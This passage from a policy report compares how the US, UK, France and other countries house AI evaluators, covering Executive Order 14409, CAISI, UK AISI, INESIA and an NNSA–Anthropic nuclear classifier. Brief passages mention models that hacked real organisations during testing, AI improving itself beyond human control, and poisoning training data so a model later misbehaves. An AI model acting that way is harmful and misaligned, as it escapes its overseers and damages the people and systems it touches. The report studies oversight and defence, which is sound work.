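Commerce may also have been less protective of CAISI than the phrase "knife fight" implies. Reuters relayed a report by The Information, which cited a senior Commerce official as saying that around April Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage CAISI jointly. The official had an interest in making the department look cooperative. But if the claim is true, Lutnick was willing to share control with the White House shortly before his department fought the plan to give the intelligence agencies a larger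 role.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 gave the security agencies most of the authority over cyber testing without moving CAISI's staff. The order did not create the centre that Cairncross had proposed.

The order put the Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Secretary of War) and CISA (acting for the Secretary of Homeland Security) in charge and gave them 60 days to set up the new arrangements. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce, who would act through the director of NIST. The lead agencies could go ahead even if NIST disagreed. The order does not name CAISI. Under Biden's memorandum, Commerce had led the unclassified part of the same work.

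Subsection (a) calls for a classified benchmarking process, meaning a secret set of tests with a standard scoring method. The three lead agencies also use this process to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Before deciding whether a model qualifies, the NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. NIST is not on this list, so it is guaranteed a say in how the test is designed but not in how the NSA's director applies it. The order gives developers no right of appeal.

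It is less clear who runs the tests. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not settle what resources the benchmarking will have or what role each organisation should play. The NSA is the most likely candidate because it has the expertise and makes the determination, but the wording would also allow a joint team, or even CAISI staff working on a classified system.

Subsection (b) describes a voluntary framework through which developers could do three things:

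1. They could ask the government to determine whether a model still under development counts as covered.
2. They could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. They could work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

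The access period lasts at most 30 days and ends with the model's release to trusted partners. The public might not get the model until later. Based on timings that UK AISI published in 2024, a month would be enough for automated tests and some manual work, but probably too short for full red teaming or an uplift study. The access period applies to covered models, but the NSA can hardly decide that a model is covered without testing it first, and the order doesn't specify what access the agency gets for that testing.

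Access under the second step comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The condition on use is probably the most important for a developer worried about the NSA, because it gives the company grounds to ask for terms that would limit the government to testing and keep the model out of intelligence collection or cyber operations. However, the order requires only "appropriate" conditions and does not define them, so the protection depends on the terms the two sides agree on.

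Subsection (c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That limit does not apply to the government's other powers. The Congressional Research Service reports that by early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser on AI, said around the same time that Trump would never set up a formal licensing regime. Joe Miller, who reported the remark, noted that the White House was meanwhile using emergency powers to stall the most advanced models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #176 Part 2*, quotes Miller's report and complains that companies face an opaque and arbitrary process instead of a licence. This criticism seems fair, because with a published licensing rule a developer would at least know what it had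 to do. Under the order, a developer can legally decline to submit a model, but it has to guess whether officials will then use some other power to delay the release.

The section deals only with cyber capabilities. It assigns nobody to test for biological, chemical or nuclear risks, and it does not change CAISI's agreements with developers. A company could therefore have one arrangement with Commerce for the full range of risks and another, under the order, for hacking. The Congressional Research Service also warns that coverage would have gaps if developers declined to take part, and that storing sensitive model details on federal systems could attract attackers.

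### What NSPM-11 gives the NSA AI Security Center

Trump signed NSPM-11 three days after the order. It mostly concerns how the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI for their own use. He addressed it to fifteen officials, including the secretaries of War, Energy and the Treasury, but not the Secretary of Commerce, who had received Biden's memorandum.

The AI Security Center appears once. The NSA's director, through the Center, was to join the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence in forming partnerships with willing companies to help protect the most advanced American AI. One of the threats is "malicious distillation", in which someone trains a copycat model on the answers of a better one. The partnerships may include:

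- sharing intelligence about threats,
- joint red-team exercises,
- help with vetting staff,
- security research that companies cannot do alone,
- stronger physical and computer security at data centres.

Biden had asked the Center to assess how much damage a model could do if misused. Under NSPM-11, its main task is to keep models from people who would misuse them. Joint red-teaming could still reveal what a model can do, but NSPM-11 doesn't require it to. The NSA's director may well use the Center to run the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409, though neither document directs him to.

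A separate clause gave the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The science adviser and the National Cyber Director would review the methods before publication, "where appropriate". NIST, the government's specialist in measurement, has no role. The clause covers systems that the security agencies use, so it does not displace CAISI's work on commercial models, but it could leave the government with two sets of test methods, one partly classified.

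The loss of Biden's memorandum probably matters more to CAISI than anything in its replacement, NSPM-11. The new memorandum does not instruct Commerce to lead unclassified testing, Energy to test models for nuclear risk, or any agency to plan classified chemical and biological tests. It also drops the requirement that agencies send CAISI their results within 30 days. A classified annex was due within 90 days and may address some of these omissions. The agencies can continue without instructions, because NSPM-11 leaves their legal powers unchanged and CAISI's agreements are voluntary. But if the NSA or an Energy laboratory wants to withhold a result, CAISI can no longer cite a presidential order that requires sharing it.

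A week later Trump signed another memorandum, NSPM-12, which replaced a 1990 directive and expanded the NSA's authority over the security of the government's national security systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems* (2026). The memorandum covers government networks, so it has little direct bearing on who tests commercial models.

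### The August framework and open-weight models

The White House finished the voluntary framework in August 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that the government could test qualifying models for up to 30 days before wider release, and that officials had told the major developers that the programme would not include open-weight models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text more than a month after the order's deadline. Outsiders therefore could not see what "use" and "nondisclosure" meant in practice.

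On the day developers learned of the exclusion, Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. He also argued that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of getting through the process. The administration sees open models as a way to cut costs, support research and compete with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have released increasingly capable open-weight models.

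Excluding open-weight models is hard to defend on safety grounds. If testers find a problem in a closed model after its release, the company can restrict access or change the model on its servers, but a developer cannot recall open-weight files once people have copied them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for open-weight models than for closed ones. In the exclusion's favour, Chinese companies would be unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA, so including open weights would mostly have burdened American firms. CAISI can also test open models once they are public, as it did with one of DeepSeek's, although by then everyone else has access to them too.

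### The Super Intelligence Force

In late September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named for his preferred term for AI, to coordinate federal policy. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces his post. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group alongside the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of these leaders comes from Commerce, and they report to the president and his chief of staff.

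The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend how the government should oversee it. It is also reviewing how agencies learn about AI-related breaches and failures. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the Force had adopted its charter. The Force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study three subjects, which RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of models and accountability for them.

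The Force's leaders have spoken more about incidents and audits than about which agency should test models. Clayton told an interviewer that the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk (2026) reported that the Force was considering mandatory incident reports from developers. Scott Kupor, the vice chair, discussed having independent auditors report to company boards and letting officials check compliance. He promised in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that the government would not simply "wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work".

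Unlike the evaluation centre that Cairncross proposed in the spring, the Force coordinates policy and writes recommendations, and public accounts of its mandate do not include testing models. But the official who would have hosted that centre now leads the Force, which will advise the president on federal oversight, and no one from Commerce is among its leaders. If the intelligence agencies still want to run the evaluations, they are in a much better position to ask for that role than they were in May.

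CAISI may be moving towards the White House. The three senior officials due to move there would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to The Information, as relayed by Reuters, and a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce. The centre was in a weak position to resist. It had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and by November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story. Some critics quoted in the story feared that the White House would politicise CAISI's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

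Trump replaced Biden's division of the work without going through Congress, and a later president could replace Trump's in the same way. A statute would be harder to undo. Besides Representative Gottheimer's November bill, which would give the NSA a strong role, the Congressional Research Service mentions a 2025 House bill on AI and civil rights that would require certain models to be tested before deployment, and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with provisions on security testing.

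In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin still expects a strong AI law to be hard to pass, even though Democrats won large majorities in the midterm elections. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks some narrower measures might get that much support, such as whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reports to Congress, but neither would settle which agency does the testing.

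### Who does what, by risk area

The table shows the division of work under the public documents as of late 2026. The last column covers only the government's own decisions. In the first four rows, the developer still decides whether to release a model, unless officials use another legal power to stop it.

| Risk area | Who tests | Who advises or lends expertise | Who decides for the government |
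|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, through the classified benchmark (closed models only); CAISI, under its own agreements | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser and NIST on the benchmark's design; TRAINS members on CAISI's tests | The NSA's director, on whether a model is a covered frontier model |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CAISI | Energy's laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, through TRAINS | No official named |
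| Nuclear and radiological weapons | The Energy Department, by its expertise and past assignment; its 2024 instructions have lapsed | CAISI and the NSA, through TRAINS | No official named |
| Harmful autonomous behaviour | CAISI, by past assignment; its 2024 instructions have lapsed | No agency named | No official named |
| AI that military and intelligence agencies use themselves | The agency that wants to use the system | The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence, who write the test methods | The head of that agency |

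## How do the United Kingdom and other countries place their evaluators?

Britain keeps its AI evaluators in a civilian department but has them work closely with its intelligence, defence and policing bodies. In France, the prime minister's defence and security secretariat helps steer a group of mostly civilian organisations. Several other countries put their evaluators in industry ministries or research institutes, further from the security agencies.

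### A civilian institute with security partners

UK AISI opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The institute has no regulatory powers, so it cannot demand a model or stop a release.

UK AISI recruits much like a research laboratory. In mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofits, and some of its policy staff came from the national security community. Its advisory board included both national security figures and machine-learning researchers such as Yoshua Bengio.

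Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told a House of Commons committee that the name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Computer Weekly that the institute had focused on security "from the start".

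If both men were right, the change was mostly in name. The institute's later research partly supports them. It still studies whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, how people could control a system that does not, and how AI might influence people's opinions. A conventional security agency would probably not have chosen all of those subjects.

The government did add partners. Kyle told the UK Parliament that the institute would work with Dstl (the defence ministry's laboratory), the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) and the national security community. It would also build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects British networks. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry for policing and domestic security, on subjects such as stopping abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

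Some of these partnerships are more clearly defined than others. A team that works jointly with the Home Office is a specific arrangement, but "building on the expertise" of the National Cyber Security Centre could mean anything from an occasional phone call to a shared test. Ministers later gave the cyber partnership at least one concrete task. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that in October 2026 they told the institute, the Centre and the culture and digital ministry to work out how to contain incidents caused by AI agents, after several models had hacked real organisations during testing.

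### The interim director from GCHQ

In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, became the institute's interim director. Transformer, which broke the news in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, judged that the appointment would probably strengthen the institute's partnerships with the intelligence agencies. According to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*, he had worked at GCHQ both on understanding threats from AI and on getting the intelligence community to adopt it faster, which are the two sides of the problem that critics worry about.

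Beaumont left in August 2026. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he was returning to a previous position at GCHQ and that Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, would replace him.

The institute stayed in a civilian department throughout the former GCHQ official's time in charge, and his appointment does not mean that GCHQ chose the tests or saw the results. But a director who returns to an intelligence agency takes with him detailed knowledge of what developers' unreleased models can do and how to test them, and a formal rule about sharing documents would do little to limit that. For a developer deciding how much to show a civilian evaluator, the movement of senior staff may matter almost as much as which department the evaluator belongs to.

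The duties listed in an AI Security Institute advertisement for the director's job included leading the institute's engagement with the national security community, so its security links did not depend on Beaumont alone.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT, the science ministry. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of the government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the civil service to use AI moved there too. Months later, many descriptions of the institute, including the footer of its own web pages, still placed it in DSIT.

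The institute is still in a civilian department, but its new colleagues in the Cabinet Office are more powerful and, on average, more concerned with security than those it had in the science ministry. The science ministry funds research and has modest influence in Whitehall. The Cabinet Office is close to the prime minister and has long housed the officials who coordinate national security policy and intelligence assessment.

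There was soon some evidence of the access this brings. In September the government appointed Jade Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, as its vice-chair and as security adviser to the new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about the danger of AI systems that improve themselves without human direction. He drew on their warning before a parliamentary committee, and 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair. However, Leung had already been advising the previous prime minister on AI while the institute was in DSIT, so the institute had access to Downing Street before the move.

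The reorganisation also had drawbacks. Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. It also cites industry estimates that the changes could take six months, which is a long time for an institute whose subject changes so fast.

Britain has the same conflict of interest as the US Commerce Department. DSIT was supposed to help the AI industry grow, and on the day of the name change in 2025 it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy. The Cabinet Office now has to spread AI through the civil service while employing the people who might find that a model is unsafe. Moving evaluators out of a technology ministry doesn't remove this conflict if the work of promoting AI moves with them.

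### What UK AISI publishes and what it keeps back

UK AISI publishes research papers, blog posts, summaries of trends, and Inspect, a free software tool for running evaluations. Developers also publish some of its findings. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities that the institute found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

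One of the AI Security Institute's 2026 cyber evaluations is a good example of what it is willing to release. The institute compared the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models with those of closed ones. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

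This is useful for the public to know. If a closed model shows a worrying new ability, people defending computer networks can expect roughly half a year before anyone can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. The result includes the models' names and the size of the gap, neither of which would help someone carry out an attack.

The institute says only that it withholds some material because it is sensitive, so outsiders have to guess what it left out of any particular report. For a cyber test, the most likely omissions are records of successful attacks, flaws that software makers have not yet fixed, and the prompts that got the best performance out of the model. Another expert would need those details to check the work. Readers of the open-weight comparison can see the direction of the trend but cannot verify much of the evidence behind it.

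The letter to Burnham shows that the institute's superiors can also affect what it publishes. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as a briefing, and the prime minister asked them to make it public. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber task AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling in under five months. Burnham wanted to alarm people about this, so he had good reason to publish the letter. A prime minister might be less willing to publish an embarrassing result.

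### Dstl and LASR

Dstl mainly serves the armed forces. Testing a system for them is a different job from testing a developer's model for risks to the public, even when the methods are similar.

Suppose the army wants software that recognises vehicles in pictures from a drone. The army knows who will use it and roughly where, and can specify how often it must be right. Dstl or a contractor can then test how well it works in snow, at dusk and with a smudged lens, and whether an enemy could fool it with paint or netting. If the software fails, the army can ask for a better version or decline to buy it.

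UK AISI usually has no such specification. It tests a general-purpose model that millions of people may use, so it has to consider what the most dangerous of them might do with it. It also can't refuse to buy the model on the public's behalf. The two kinds of tester may draw opposite conclusions from the same score. A model that is very good at breaking into networks would worry an institute concerned with public safety, but a military cyber unit may want to buy it.

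A defence laboratory that assesses public risk will tend to be good at testing whether a system works and whether an enemy can break it, but it may give less attention to what a teenager or a fraudster could do with it. This is the main reason to keep defence testing separate from public risk assessment, or at least to be clear about which one a test is for. However, Dstl has scientists who understand chemical and biological weapons, and UK AISI should ask for their help.

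LASR has a different purpose, which Plexal, a firm that helps to run it, describes in *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security* as reducing risks both "to and from AI". The government launched LASR in November 2024 with about £8.2 million and invited companies to add more. Its partners include GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, Dstl, the Foreign Office, UK AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, according to *UK launches LASR at NATO Cyber Defence Conference* by ADS, the defence industry's trade association.

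LASR differs from UK AISI mainly in studying how AI systems themselves can be attacked. TechRadar's *UK Government reveals all on its new bid to boost AI Security* describes research into vulnerabilities in AI tools, and LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* adds supply chain security. A typical question would be whether an attacker could tamper with a system's training data so that it later misbehaves. UK AISI more often asks what harm a person could do with a model that works as intended.

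Both bodies are concerned with AI-assisted hacking and with attacks that defeat a model's safeguards, so their subjects overlap in practice. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*, a news article on the launch, remarked that the two seemed to cover many of the same subjects. The launch speech also mentioned that AI could help intelligence agencies collect and analyse more useful intelligence. That is weak evidence of what LASR does, because LASR is a research partnership and the remark was about AI in general. But the government was clearly thinking about defence and intelligence uses at the same time.

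### How the United States limited British testing

Britain's evaluators depend on American companies for access to their models, whichever British department houses the evaluators. In September 2026, news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. UK AISI wrote that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

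Accounts differ on how far the restriction went. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had blocked access for every testing body outside the United States, but The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that anyone reliant on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

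The episode shows how fragile the British arrangement is, but it gives little evidence about whether placing the evaluator in a security agency would make it more reliable. The White House might have been more willing to trust GCHQ with a sensitive model, since GCHQ has shared intelligence with the NSA for about eighty years. But the reported request went to the companies, and GCHQ would have needed their cooperation too.

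### France's INESIA

France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on January 31, 2025. It is less of an institute than the name suggests. Campus France explains that the government brought existing bodies together without creating a new legal structure. LNE (2025) lists the four members, which are very different organisations:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency.
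- Inria, the national research institute for computer science.
- LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory, which had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years.
- PEReN, a government centre of technical expertise for digital regulators.

The prime minister's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise lead them, according to Indiplomacy. Besides its cybersecurity work, the secretariat prepares the president's defence councils, where ministers and military chiefs settle policy on matters such as nuclear deterrence and intelligence. In October 2026 President Macron devoted a whole council to AI, as Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* reported.

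This brings evaluators close to the top of the security establishment without putting them in a spy agency. ANSSI answers to the secretariat and is separate from France's foreign intelligence service, whereas the National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ. If ANSSI finds a flaw in widely used software, nobody else in the agency has the job of exploiting it. The separation is incomplete because the secretariat also deals with intelligence policy, but it avoids the most obvious conflict inside the NSA.

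INESIA's public programme is mostly about regulation and method. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* describes the eleven projects in INESIA's plan for 2026 and 2027. INESIA will supply testing tools to the 16 or more French regulators that enforce the European Union's AI Act. It will also build an open-source reference library for testing detectors of AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Other projects cover the risks of the most capable models, systems of AI agents, and shared equipment for running tests.

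SEPIA, a project led by ANSSI, is the closest to security work. It aims to catalogue known attacks on AI products and develop ways to test for them, with help from the defence ministry's AI agency and laboratories that already evaluate computer security. Outside auditors would then carry out the tests, much as private laboratories do under NIAP in the United States. In August 2026 ANSSI was looking for a contractor to review its approach, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026). Seeking outside review is a good sign, though it also suggests that the methods were not finished.

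SEPIA assesses whether an AI product can withstand attack, so it is more like LASR than like UK AISI's tests of dangerous abilities. LeMagIT observed that, for those abilities, people generally had to rely on developers' own assessments of offensive hacking and of nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. INESIA hoped to provide a counterweight to those assessments by choosing research projects, assessing safeguards and assembling test data. INESIA's plan, as LeMagIT describes it, does not include routine testing of unreleased models, and the most important results have no public deadlines.

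INESIA has no enforcement powers. It advises French regulators, who do, but under the AI Act the European Commission supervises the general-purpose models that companies like OpenAI and Google sell. A worrying French finding about such a model would therefore have to go to the Commission to have much legal effect.

Its members can spend their own money in the meantime. In autumn 2026, Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the security and reliability of AI, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). This is a sensible way to build expertise, but it will probably be some time before anyone can judge the French arrangement by its test results.

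### Industry ministries and research institutes

Canada and Australia placed their institutes in their industry ministries. Both ministries promote technology companies, so they have the same mixed duties as the US Commerce Department, and neither runs intelligence operations. Australia's assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy signed the country's May 2026 agreement with UK AISI to share research and information on AI capabilities, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

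An industry ministry can still receive secrets if the government sets up a way to deliver them. Britain and Canada renewed their agreement in October 2026, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* provides for sharing information through "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". The Five Eyes are the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The two countries' civilian institutes will apparently exchange ordinary research directly and send the most sensitive reports through channels the security agencies already use. This seems much simpler than moving either institute into an intelligence agency, although it gives those agencies some influence over which reports the institutes receive.

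South Korea put its AI evaluators in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory. They have engineers nearby and more distance from ministers than civil servants would have. But the laboratory also develops AI, so they may have to assess technology that resembles their colleagues' work.

Japan placed its AI evaluators in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which the economy ministry oversees. The agency also certifies the security of computer products under the Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book. It is probably the closest foreign equivalent to NIST, with experience in formal testing and no intelligence mission.

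### What a comparison between countries can show

Britain and the United States should make a good comparison because until July 2026 both had civilian institutes that relied on voluntary agreements, and the institutes had arranged to share research and testing. But Transformer reported that OpenAI and Anthropic credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and, in the same documents, credited CAISI with none.

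Both institutes are civilian, so the type of host cannot explain the difference between them. CAISI's much smaller budget may explain part of it, and politics probably explains some of the rest. The White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The count of vulnerabilities may also be misleading, because developers choose what to put in their documents and CAISI could have reported flaws privately.

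France's different legal system also complicates the comparison. French regulators enforce a law that has no close British or American equivalent, so INESIA has good reason to work on tools for them. Its modest record on dangerous capabilities is weak evidence of whether a defence secretariat makes a good supervisor, because the French government gave it other work.

Britain's change of host could be more informative. The institute kept most of its work when it moved to the Cabinet Office, so a clear change in what it published or which models it received might have been related to the move. But Britain also had a new prime minister, the institute had a new director, and the White House interfered with its access, all within about three months. These effects will be hard to separate in a few years' time.

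The foreign cases show that a civilian institute can have a director from an intelligence agency and still publish useful cyber findings, and that a security secretariat can help steer work that is mostly open. This suggests that a government does not have to choose between a closed agency with expert testers and an open agency that lacks expertise, though it does not prove that either arrangement is a good one.

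The table compares the three countries with the fullest public record, as of late 2026.

| Part of placement | United States | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the evaluators? | Commerce, for CAISI; other agencies lend specialists | The Cabinet Office; DSIT until July 2026 | INESIA's four members, each with its own staff |
| Who holds the agreement with the developer? | CAISI, for its own tests; the 2026 order has a separate voluntary framework for cyber | UK AISI | Unclear; INESIA has no legal structure of its own |
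| Do the tests run on classified systems? | They can, and the cyber benchmark is classified | Unclear; the institute works with security agencies and withholds sensitive results | Unclear; much of the planned software is open-source |
| Who decides what follows from a result? | The NSA's director, on whether a model is covered; no official named for most other risks | Ministers, on the government's response; the developer, on release | French regulators within their own areas; the European Commission for general-purpose models |

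## What can a security agency bring to testing that a civilian body lacks?

Security agencies know things about weapons, spies and hacking that civilian testers do not, and they employ people who have used that knowledge. Whether that justifies hosting the evaluators there depends on how much the knowledge improves a test and whether an agency could share it with a civilian evaluator instead.

### Himes's argument for early access

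Representative Jim Himes said at a Politico conference in May 2026 that it would be "insane" to deny intelligence agencies early access. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) quotes him describing the NSA as "where our real computational brains are". He wanted to be sure it had "the most capable hacking tools".

Himes didn't explain his reasoning, but it can be inferred. A model that finds unknown software flaws puts American networks at risk as soon as an adversary has something similar. Anthropic estimated that tools comparable to Mythos could be widely available within six to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. The NSA protects the government's most sensitive networks and tracks many of the foreign hackers who would want such a tool. If the agency first sees a model on release day,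 it loses time it could have spent fixing those networks. It may also be able to tell whether a model's attack is new or already used by foreign spies.

The NSA got this access without hosting the government's evaluators. Several people told Defense One that the agency was already testing Mythos when Himes spoke. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Himes's phrase "hacking tools" suggests that he was thinking of the NSA's own use of them at least as much as of risk assessment. Bennet (2026) writes in *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* that the agency is interested in every model partly so that it can acquire the best technology faster.

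A better argument for a security host is that civilian evaluators may not know what to ask for. Someone who has never seen the intelligence on a foreign weapons programme cannot know to request a report that would change the test. A specialist who is present when a model answers might also recognise part of the answer and ask a follow-up question that nobody would have thought to prepare. Evaluators lose some of this expertise when an agency shares its knowledge through committees and documents.

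### Types of classified threat knowledge

Classified threat knowledge covers several kinds of secret, which are useful at different points in a test:

- **Weapons information** covers how a weapon works and which problems defeated earlier attempts to build one. It helps a tester tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.
- **Adversaries' plans and abilities** include which governments or groups want a weapon and what they still lack. A model that explains a step they have all mastered adds little to the danger, while one that supplies the missing step adds a lot.
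- **Attack methods** include the techniques of foreign hackers and software flaws that the public doesn't know about. Testers can check whether a model finds them independently.
- **Weaknesses in a country's own defences** show how much damage a given ability could do.

A civilian evaluator without this knowledge could pass a dangerous model, which is the mistake people mostly worry about, but it could also raise the alarm over instructions that any weapons scientist would know are useless. Too many false alarms would delay harmless models and make developers less willing to listen to the next warning.

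Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. American law treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists, in principle even if a private citizen works it out. A company that prompted its model for weapon designs and then tried to check them could end up holding secrets it has no right to possess.

### How the nuclear-weapons agency and Anthropic worked together

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it to develop nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the pilot would run until February 2025 and had moved on to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amazon Web Services helped prepare the model for government use. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top-secret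 environment.

After a year of this testing, the two sides started building a safeguard. Anthropic describes the work in a post about its nuclear safeguards:

1. The NNSA used what its red team had learned to write a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon, as opposed to nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team.
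2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at over 300.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic made changes and the two sides repeated the process.

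The US National Nuclear Security Administration knew which questions a real weapons builder would need to ask, and Anthropic could not find that out alone. Anthropic had its users' conversations, which it had promised to protect. Invented prompts let each side check the other's work without sharing what it had to keep private.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%. If its only errors were the 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed, about 73% of the prompts were concerning, which leaves only about 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300.

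Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that a classifier raises no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about a fifth of the time. That error rate would be a serious problem in real use, where most nuclear conversations are presumably about homework or the news. Given 10,000 harmless conversations and ten dangerous ones, for example, the classifier would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones and raise about 200 false alarms.

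Anthropic ran into false alarms when it tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. The classifier flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons that were prompted by events in the Middle East, but a second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic gave no accuracy figures for real conversations, and it is very hard to count the dangerous ones that a filter misses.

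The 96% figure also measures the filter's performance, not Claude's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA's red team found, so the public doesn't know whether the models could have helped anyone build a bomb.

### Which knowledge can a civilian evaluator borrow?

The nuclear project lent expertise in three ways that would also work between two government agencies. Specialists with clearances can take part in the test themselves, or write questions or warning signs for others to use. They can also score the answers and send back only the grades, so the evaluator never has to learn the secret.

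Cleared specialists can follow up on a surprising answer, but they still work for their home agency, which may want them back. Written questions are easy to reuse, but they become outdated, and a very specific question can reveal the secret it is based on. Remote scoring protects secrets best, but the evaluator has to trust grades it cannot check.

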